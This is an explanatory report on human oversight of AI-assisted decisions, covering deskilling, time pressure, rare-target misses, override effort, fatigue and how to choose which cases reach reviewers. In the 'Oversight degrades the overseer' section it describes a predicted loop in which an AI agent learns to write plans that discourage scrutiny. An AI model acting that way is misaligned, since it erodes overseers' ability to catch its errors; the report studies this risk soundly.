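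The experienced Norwegian doctors started with a lower detection rate than their juniors, so they seem to have had room to improve. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the software, although the juniors may also have overestimated the size of growths. Either way, years of practice are an imperfect measure of skill.

A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities suggests that even doctors with high detection rates may benefit from AI software. The study, described by the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, randomised whole facilities. Adenoma detection rose by four percentage points where the software was available and fell slightly elsewhere.

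### A fall in detection when the AI was off

If experience offers some protection, an organisation also needs to know whether working with a model reduces that protection. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the software was on or off depending on the date.

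The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

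Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. That would be a change of habit as much as a loss of ability, and a habit might recover faster. But the study has several rival explanations, most of which the researchers themselves raise:

- **Different patients.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment did not capture.
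- **Busier doctors.** The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but the study had no record of this.
- **Luck in the first period.** The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. An unusually good run tends to end whether or not AI arrives.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below their rate of 28.4% before they had AI. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for it. A change in the patients would explain why detection fell both with and without AI, though doctors who rely on software may also search less carefully while it is on. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear whether patients were harmed.

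*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The appraisal also notes that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists.

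### Later tests in Norway and Japan

In the third phase of Pedersen and colleagues' trial, the doctors worked without the software again. Experienced doctors found growths in 27.2% of examinations, down from 28.3% before they had used it. Less experienced doctors found them in 36.3%, up from 31.9%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian result does not directly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Averaging over the whole third phase could also hide an early dip.

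The trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The juniors would normally have improved during the roughly 17 months between the first and third phases, so an unchanged rate could hide some lost learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists is also reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and those with low rates did not change significantly. Here too, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill.

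Sánchez rates the evidence for skill loss as a signal from a single study. That seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss less likely. But none of these studies followed people who had used a model on every case for years, the kind of use many organisations are planning.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people need practice to stay able to supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Supervisors must pay attention, understand what the agent is doing and know the underlying job, and they keep these abilities by using them. The more the agent does, the less practice they get, so they are least prepared for the rare failures when they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation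 in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny, which would weaken supervision further.

The point about practice is persuasive, but there is still little evidence for it in AI-assisted work, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Much of what the paper cites comes from other tasks, including measurements of essay writers' brain activity and software developers' accounts of their own work.

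The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that the two differ because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. By the same reasoning, reviewers who get only a score from a model should be at less risk than people who supervise agents. A child-protection team with a score, for example, still reads the allegation and discusses the family. The risk would grow if a model also summarised the file and the team stopped reading the original.

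### What might keep skills alive

Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, enforced breaks and periodic retraining. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and giving people who miss them a rest or more training. The paper does not test whether any of these measures preserves skill. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposed showing the AI's confidence, teaching readers how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test those remedies either.

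The most relevant evidence is on regular unaided work, but it is hard to interpret. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their later examinations without AI. If they did lose skill, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and if they didn't, the study can't show whether unaided work helps. In Norway, doctors who returned to working entirely without AI had no clear loss of skill, but there was no comparison group that kept using AI.

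Asking reviewers to judge each case before they see the score would also give them constant practice. Researchers have tested this as a protection against over-reliance, with mixed results, but the experiments were too short to show whether it preserves skill.

An organisation could test whether regular unaided work preserves skill by randomly choosing half its reviewers to work without scores one day a week. Both groups would decide a set of seeded cases without scores at the start and again six months later. If the group with unaided days kept more of its accuracy, that would suggest the practice helps.

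Unaided days may harm the people whose cases are reviewed then, because they lose the model's help. In the Polish study's later period, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per 100 with AI than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Where the model clearly improves decisions, reviewers could practise on old cases instead, which would take up their time but put nobody at risk.

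## What happens to decisions when reviewers are short of time?

A skilled reviewer still needs time to discover that a score is wrong. When time is short, reviewers may search each file less thoroughly, and over a long session they may tire. Even without a deadline, people often miss what they are looking for when it is rare, and they leave mistakes alone when correcting them takes more work than accepting them. A long queue probably makes both of these problems worse, although most experiments on them did not vary the workload.

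### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Some of the strongest evidence on time per case comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners worked without an AI model. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied the office in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*. It gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that allowance by roughly 10% to 15% at each promotion.

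| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

The researchers matched 1.4 million applications to about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, which controls for lasting differences in how strict examiners are. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not have received easier ones.

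As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications they granted increased by 19 percentage points, or by 11 points after allowing for years of experience. They also seem to have searched less. The share of each patent's cited earlier inventions found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points. They also made relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions.

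The additional patents appear to have been weaker. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if a GS-14 examiner had granted it, and 42 points less likely after eight. However, additional weak patents can't explain all of the 42-point gap. If the grant rate rose from about 54% to 73%, roughly a quarter of GS-14 patents would be additional ones. Even if owners renewed none of the additional patents and all of the others, the renewal rate would fall by only 26 points. Something else must have changed too, so these figures are a poor guide to how much weaker the additional patents were.

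Promotion also brings lighter supervision, but two findings count against this as the explanation for the extra grants. Examiners gain the right to sign off their own work only at the last two steps, yet grants rose after earlier promotions too. Grant rates also tended to drift down the longer someone stayed in a grade, which does not look like growing laxity. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less, and the data can't rule this out.

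Patent examiners must by law grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, so having less time pushed decisions towards granting, the default. In AI-assisted review, the default is often the model's recommendation. A hurried reviewer might plausibly follow it because they haven't found a reason to reject it, though the patent study can't confirm this.

### Does time pressure increase reliance on the model?

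Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
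|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers abandoned for the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

In the fourth row, an answer counts as correct if it falls on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA test.

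Time pressure made the experts less accurate when they worked alone and slightly more reliant on the AI when they had it (p = 0.017). Their accuracy with the AI hardly fell, though the smaller loss could be due to chance. People whose judgment suffers under time pressure have good reason to rely more on a useful adviser, so greater reliance is not necessarily over-reliance. It would do harm when the adviser is wrong. Experts under time pressure did not abandon right answers more often, but when they did abandon them, their errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each group, the researchers did not test that difference for significance.

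The rise in reliance may also be smaller than it looks. Rosbach and colleagues measured it by comparing each assisted estimate with one the same person had made two weeks earlier. People's estimates vary from day to day, and hurried ones probably vary more, which could raise measured reliance even if the AI had no more influence. The researchers also note that a countdown differs from the pressure of a full caseload.

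Other results conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. The effect may depend on whether reviewers have time before or after they see the AI's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), an article on AI in emergency medicine, summarises research in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly if they had enough time afterwards. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's.

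Taking longer over a decision doesn't guarantee more scrutiny either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when the stakes were higher, yet they tended to defer more to wrong recommendations. They may have spent the extra time doubting themselves, as participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done.

Time pressure can lower accuracy and increase reliance on the model at the same time, but the evidence for a large increase in reliance is weak. If hurried reviewers rely on a model that is usually right, overall accuracy may barely change until the model starts to fail.

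### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The effect appears even when people can look for as long as they like, so giving reviewers more time may not remove it.

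Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

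The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, for example, and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Low motivation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but interruptions and a heavier workload remain possible.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of why this happens. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Demanding more evidence is partly rational. Suppose a shadow is 20 times as likely to appear in a woman with cancer as in one without. If half the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 95% chance of having it, but if 1% do, her chance is 17%. A radiologist should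 be less certain in the second case, but a 17% chance of cancer may still justify another test.

Feedback can strengthen the effect of rarity on decisions. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to identify abnormal blood cells, which made up half the images at first and then a fifth. When participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, there was little or no change. People learn from a long run of correct "normal" answers that abnormal cells are rare. Caseworkers may seldom get such feedback, but they often know that fraud is rare, and Lyu and colleagues note that knowing how common something is can produce the same effect.

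An AI that flags suspicious cases changes the base rates a reviewer faces. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 students looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so cancer was present in 18% of flagged images and 5% of the rest. The students had some reason to be less suspicious of unflagged images, but those images contained a third of the cancers.

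Overall, the students missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Absent", than when only suspicious images did. However, students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the AI showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the messages did more harm than good.

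The model's mistakes can also become rare targets. If 98% of its recommendations are right, a reviewer is looking for one error in 50. Reviewers may find it harder to stay alert for errors as the model gets more accurate, although these visual-search experiments did not test that directly.

Simple remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Adding cases with known targets worked better. In their experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers also inserted 50 displays with feedback after each answer. This worked about equally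 well whether the inserted displays all contained a T and were scattered through the task (50 students) or came in a single block with a T in half of them (52 students).

Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit of inserting targets depended on how closely they resembled the real ones. By the same logic, a benefits office that adds forged tenancy agreements to the queue might help caseworkers spot other forged agreements but not undeclared earnings. Adding targets may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, but the bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there.

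### When correcting the model takes more work

A reviewer may need only one click to accept a recommendation but have to write a justification to override it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

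They randomly varied three things and measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Workers who flagged an error also had to enter the right figure, or only had to flag it | With the extra step, workers flagged fewer figures, accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer right ones |
| The AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
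| The most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, or there was no bonus | No meaningful effect |

Requiring workers to supply the right figure when they flagged one as wrong led them to accept more errors, as the paper's abstract emphasises, but it did not reduce overall accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a fuller analysis found no difference. The requirement seems to have discouraged flagging in general, including mistaken flags. Whether that is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The requirement might suit an office where needless overrides do most of the harm, but not one where a missed error could send a child back to a dangerous home.

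The bonus may have failed because it was small and few people could win it, or because workers were already trying hard. Some errors were also difficult to catch. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those with errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Workers who lack that knowledge can't gain it from extra pay, and extra time may not help them either.

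Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the 1,230 workers who had completed an earlier survey, those more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. This does not show that managers should encourage scepticism, because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, and more than half of the figures they scored were wrong, which favours people who doubt the AI.

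Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging creates no extra work for the person who does it. An office with too few staff for that could ask reviewers for a short reason both when they accept and when they override. This would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal, but it would slow down every case, and the experiment did not test it.

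### Tiredness over a shift

Warnings about "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI are often based on argument rather than measurement. Mitchell and colleagues' account of tired supervisors, for example, is partly a prediction. In the theoretical paper *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) allows that fatigue can reduce review capacity but does not measure by how much. To measure fatigue, researchers have to show that accuracy or acceptance changes during a session for some reason other than differences between the cases.

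Faster reviewing can have causes other than fatigue. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Their attention may have flagged, but people also get faster with practice. Everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have taken longer to read. The software did not record the order of the others, so the researchers could not check whether accuracy fell towards the end. Ten tables are also far fewer than a caseworker might handle in a shift.

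Comparing morning decisions with afternoon ones has a similar weakness, because different cases may arrive at different times, as they did in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied. An organisation could get a clearer answer by randomising the order of its queue and placing similar seeded cases early and late in the shift. If reviewers follow more wrong recommendations late in the shift, they probably need breaks or shorter sessions, but if they only get faster, they may be getting used to the work.

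### Setting a caseload limit

Naito expresses the basic constraint as a formula:

number of cases × time needed per case ≤ review capacity

Ten reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for casework have 300 hours between them. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, they can handle 450 cases a week. If 600 arrive, the team must leave 150 unreviewed or cut the average review to 30 minutes. Cutting the time is tempting because every case still appears in the statistics as reviewed. The team could instead send reviewers fewer cases, for instance by raising the threshold for review.

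Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. By Naito's formula, doubling a fixed staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. His argument concerns fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easier to write. It applies less well to a hospital whose patient numbers are fairly stable.

Deciding how long a proper review takes is difficult. In the patent study, after adjusting for experience, the first two cuts in hours raised the grant rate by less than two percentage points in total, while the next four raised it by about nine. This suggests that reviewers can cope with a small cut more easily than a large one. The evidence is imperfect, because examiners spend little time in the lowest grades and the last two cuts coincided with lighter supervision. Frakes and Wasserman accept that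 experienced examiners may need less time, but doubt that they need only half as much. In a proposal described by The Hamilton Project (2023), a US economic policy initiative, they recommend giving examiners more time, particularly those in higher grades.

An organisation could find out how much time its reviewers need by randomly giving them different amounts of time for similar cases with known answers. The test should include enough wrong recommendations to show whether hurried reviewers still catch them. If the model is usually right, average accuracy could be high even when reviewers miss its errors.

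The limit should also allow for the extra time it takes to override a recommendation. If accepting one takes 20 minutes and overriding one takes 50, a reviewer who has to close three cases an hour can meet the target only by accepting every recommendation.

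## Which cases should reach a reviewer when capacity is limited?

Most organisations cannot give every case a full review, so they have to decide how many cases to send to reviewers and which ones. Under Naito's constraint, V × L ≤ C, the number of cases (V) times the time each one needs (L) must not exceed review capacity (C). He calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but for one team in one week it is close to simple arithmetic. A team that exceeds the limit will catch a smaller share of the errors, and managers may not notice, because they mostly hear about the errors that reviewers caught.

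Naito includes in L both reading the file and the work that follows a decision, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. If a caseworker spends an extra hour writing up each fraud, a queue with more fraud takes longer to clear than an equally long queue with less. An organisation that improves its model may therefore need more reviewer hours per case, because more of the cases in the queue may be fraud.

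### Setting the threshold

Suppose a fraud team has 150 reviewer hours a week and can choose between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Frauds among them | 80 | 70 |
| Time for each case | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share of those frauds that reviewers recognise | 70% | 90% |
| Frauds found | 56 | 63 |

Reviewers find seven more frauds with the shorter queue, even though it contains ten fewer. Lowering the threshold adds 200 cases, but only ten are frauds, and hurried reviewers find seven of them. To make time for the added cases, reviewers rush the other 300 and miss 14 frauds they would otherwise have found.

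The answer changes if reviewers cope better with the shorter time. If they recognise 85% of frauds in 18 minutes, the longer queue finds 68, five more than the shorter one. The two queues find the same number when reviewers recognise just under 79% in that time. The team can't work out its reviewers' recognition rate from the model's statistics, so it has to measure how they perform at each speed, for instance with seeded cases.

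The choice of threshold also affects honest people, 420 of whom go to review under the low threshold and 230 under the high one. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of honest cases in either queue, the low threshold produces 21 wrongful refusals and the high one about 12. So even when reviewers find five more frauds in the longer queue, they also wrongly refuse nine or ten more honest people, and more still if haste makes them careless.

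A fixed threshold gives the team no control over the length of its queue. If applications double in December, so will the number of flagged cases. The team could instead review the 300 highest-scoring cases each week, which would preserve the time available for each case. But then a person's chance of review would depend partly on who else applied that week.

### The same threshold, a different queue

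A technical change to a model can greatly change which cases reach reviewers while barely affecting the model's accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. Each configuration agreed with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions.

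Yorke then applied a hypothetical review rule that flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers. For 1,200 answers, that would mean between about 11 and about 490 reviews. At 20 minutes each, 11 reviews would take a reviewer half a day, and 490 would take about four weeks.

The rule also became worse at finding errors. With the default configuration, it flagged 36.0% of the answers, and the unflagged ones were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for the whole set. With a configuration in which the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for the whole set. Overall accuracy was similar in both configurations, so a manager who checked only that figure would not have noticed the problem.

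When the model reasoned before answering, Yorke's software may have read the confidence score at a point before the final answer, which could explain much of this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also involved no reviewers, so it can't show how many errors people would have corrected. But an organisation could easily extract its scores in the same way, and its review rule would then flag almost nothing.

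The cases can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first evaluated it on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The current cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. A silent trial like this can show how long a queue will be before anyone has to work through it.

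### Three ways to choose

The table below covers 300 invented benefit claims, 100 of each kind. A team can review only 100 of them, so it needs a rule for choosing which. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and the model refuses any unreviewed claim that scores above 50%.

| Kind of claim | Average score | Right decisions by model | Right decisions by reviewer | Gain if the model would otherwise decide | Gain if the office would otherwise pay |
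|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a known fraud pattern | 90% | 90 | 92 | +2 | +82 |
| Self-employed, irregular income | 50% | 50 | 55 | +5 | +5 |
| New documents the model has not read | 20% | 80 | 95 | +15 | +15 |

**Highest score first** sends reviewers the claims that match a known fraud pattern. This is by far the best rule if the office pays every unreviewed claim, because 90 of those 100 claims are fraudulent. It is the worst of the three if the model decides the unreviewed claims, because the model already gets most of these right and reviewing them adds only two correct decisions. The rule therefore suits systems where the model's high-risk verdicts have no effect until a person acts on them. It also treats all frauds as equally costly unless the team weights the scores by the money at stake.

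**Most uncertain first** sends reviewers the cases the model is least sure about, here the self-employed claimants. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace this approach to work from 1970. Usually, the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The standard criticism, which they attribute to Madras and colleagues (2018), is that this ignores how good the reviewers are. A claim that is hard for the model may also be hard for people. The fraud analysts studied by Jesus and colleagues, for example, saw only payments that the model was unsure about, and did little better than chance when shown its score.

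The rule also depends on uncertainty being a good guide to error. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same answer to 908 questions, and 191 of those answers differed from the human coders'. Sending reviewers only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have missed just over half of the default configuration's apparent errors. Some of these may have been the coders' mistakes, but reviewers would not have seen the questions to check.

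**Greatest benefit first** sends reviewers the claims with new documents. The model is fairly confident about these claims, but reviewers do much better because they can read documents the model hasn't processed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when a person can take only a fixed share of the cases, accuracy is highest if they get the ones where their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. This holds even if the person is better at everything, because time spent on cases where their advantage is small leaves less for cases where it is large.

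Wu and colleagues express the rule with a "shadow price", which is a charge for using scarce capacity. Each case goes to whoever has the higher value of:

expected accuracy on this case − price of that person's or model's capacity

Suppose a claim goes to a reviewer only when the reviewer's advantage over the model is more than 10 percentage points. Claims with new documents would go to reviewers, whose 95% is 15 points above the model's 80%. Claims from self-employed people would stay with the model, because the reviewer's 55% is only 5 points above the model's 50%. If the team doubled its capacity to 200 claims, the threshold could fall to 4 points, and reviewers would take the self-employed claims too. Even with more reviewers, claims that match a known pattern would stay with the model unless the threshold fell below 2 points.

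The accuracy figures are hard to know. Wu and colleagues' software estimates them as it runs, but it assumes that someone finds out the right answer after every decision. In their experiments, it outperformed random assignment with both human annotators and AI models. A benefits office rarely learns the right answer to a claim it has paid, so it would have to estimate its reviewers' advantage from old cases or a special exercise.

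### Assigning cases to particular reviewers

Reviewers differ, so a team can also choose who gets each case. Suppose Ana recognises 95% of forged documents and 90% of stolen identities, while Ben recognises 90% of forged documents and 70% of stolen identities. The team has 100 cases of each kind, and each reviewer can take 100. Ana is better at both, but the pair will get 180 cases right if she takes the stolen identities and only 165 if she takes the forged documents.

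Alves and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of choice for fraud alerts. It belongs to a field called *learning to defer*, which develops software that either uses a model's answer or passes the case to a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model estimates the chance that an alert is fraudulent, and so the chance that an automatic decision would be right.
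2. A second model, trained on past decisions, estimates the chance that each analyst would decide this alert correctly.
3. A program assigns the whole batch of alerts at once to get the most right decisions, without giving any analyst more than their limit.

Without limits on each analyst's workload, a system that assigns alerts might send them all to the best analyst. Alves and colleagues set these limits for each batch, such as a day's work, because a workload that balances over a month may still be too heavy on a given day. Their method needs only one analyst's decision on each training case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case, which few organisations have.

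The researchers also weight errors differently, with a missed fraud counting about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected application in their main scenario. On average, their system reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% compared with other methods. But the bank-account applications were artificial, though modelled on real ones. The researchers also simulated the nine analysts, generating their mistakes with a formula based on features of the application and the model's score. This is a fair test of whether the software can learn patterns in people's errors, but it can't show that real analysts' errors are regular enough to learn. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

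Using the method could also cut off the evidence it relies on. Alves and colleagues trained it on alerts assigned to analysts at random. Once the system starts giving Ben only forged documents, nobody will find out whether he has improved at spotting stolen identities, and he will get no practice at it. An organisation using such a system would benefit from continuing to assign a small share of cases at random.

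Other researchers have added conditions that change during the day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the decision to send a case to an expert depends partly on how many are already waiting. A doubtful claim may be worth reviewing when the queue is empty but not when it would delay 50 more serious ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for tiredness. In its simulations, a person's accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls, in one example from a peak of 95% towards 50%. Software that accounted for this change did better than software that didn't. However, the fatigue was built into the simulated people, so the result is useful only if real reviewers tire in a similar way, and there is little evidence on that from AI-assisted review.

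### Sending part of a case

A team can also save time by asking a person to judge only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, and had an AI score all ten. They looked for the few aspects that a human should also judge in order to predict a submission's average reviewer score.

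Under their rule, the value of asking a person about an aspect is roughly:

(how strongly the new information predicts the overall score)² × (how much human opinion varies in ways the AI's scores don't predict)

The second term differs from the size of the disagreement between person and AI. If an AI always rates clarity two points too high, it disagrees with the person on every paper, but subtracting two points fixes the error without a reviewer. If it gives every paper the same mark for originality, that mark may be about right on average, but it doesn't help identify which papers are original. In the experiment, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement did clearly worse than the researchers' rule.

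The predictions were about as good with human judgments on three aspects as with judgments on all ten. With AI scores from GPT-5-mini, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with three human judgments, 0.481 with all ten and about 0.70 with none. The three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) were the same for every paper, so a conference could list them on a form and do without the software.

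This is weaker support for shorter reviews than it first appears, because no reviewer wrote one. Tan and colleagues used an AI to extract the human judgments from existing full reviews, and those same reviews supplied the scores they were trying to predict. When they used one reviewer's judgments to predict the others' scores, three aspects recovered somewhat less of the benefit of a full review. They also make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper before judging any part of it.

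The rule never selected ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it. An aspect that rarely comes up has little effect on average error, even if it matters a great deal when it does. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations name such aspects in advance and always have a person judge them. In their data, this added one question and barely reduced accuracy. For a child-protection team, the equivalent might be a rule that a person always reads the allegation, regardless of how much that improves average accuracy.

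### A random sample of the rest

All these rules rely on a model's estimates, so none of them will reliably find the cases where the model is confident but wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes the underlying problem, which is that the system learns the right answer to a case only after it sends the case to an expert and the expert has dealt with it. If it never sends a certain kind of case, it can't learn that those cases need an expert.

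The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the other cases, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with low-risk requests for advances. Tan and colleagues also recommend fully reviewing a random share of papers. Random samples mainly test the model, unlike seeded cases, which test the reviewers.

The sample has to be fairly large if fraud is rare. Suppose one unflagged claim in 200 is fraudulent. A random sample of 100 would have a 61% chance of containing no fraud, which might falsely reassure a manager. The team in the earlier example would need to review about 600 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one fraudulent claim. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 300 hours, twice the team's weekly capacity. Spread over 20 weeks, they would take 15 hours a week, or a tenth of that capacity.

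If the team set aside that tenth for the sample, it would review 30 fewer flagged claims each week and would probably miss several frauds as a result. Without the sample, though, it could not tell whether one in 200 unflagged claims was fraudulent or one in 20.

### One hour for four families

Some organisations ration reviewers' time with a much simpler rule. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met for one hour to discuss up to four reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. With four reports, they had 15 minutes for each. Hotline staff had already referred emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, for an immediate response.

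When a team ran out of time on a quieter day, the remaining reports went to an afternoon team or to one the next day. On busy days, the county required a decision on every report that day, so the lead supervisor decided the remaining ones alone.

This arrangement protects the time teams have for the reports they discuss, and no family waits long on a busy day. But a family's chance of a full discussion depends on how many other people called the hotline. Also, when a report was moved to the afternoon, the system could not display its risk score in the meeting.

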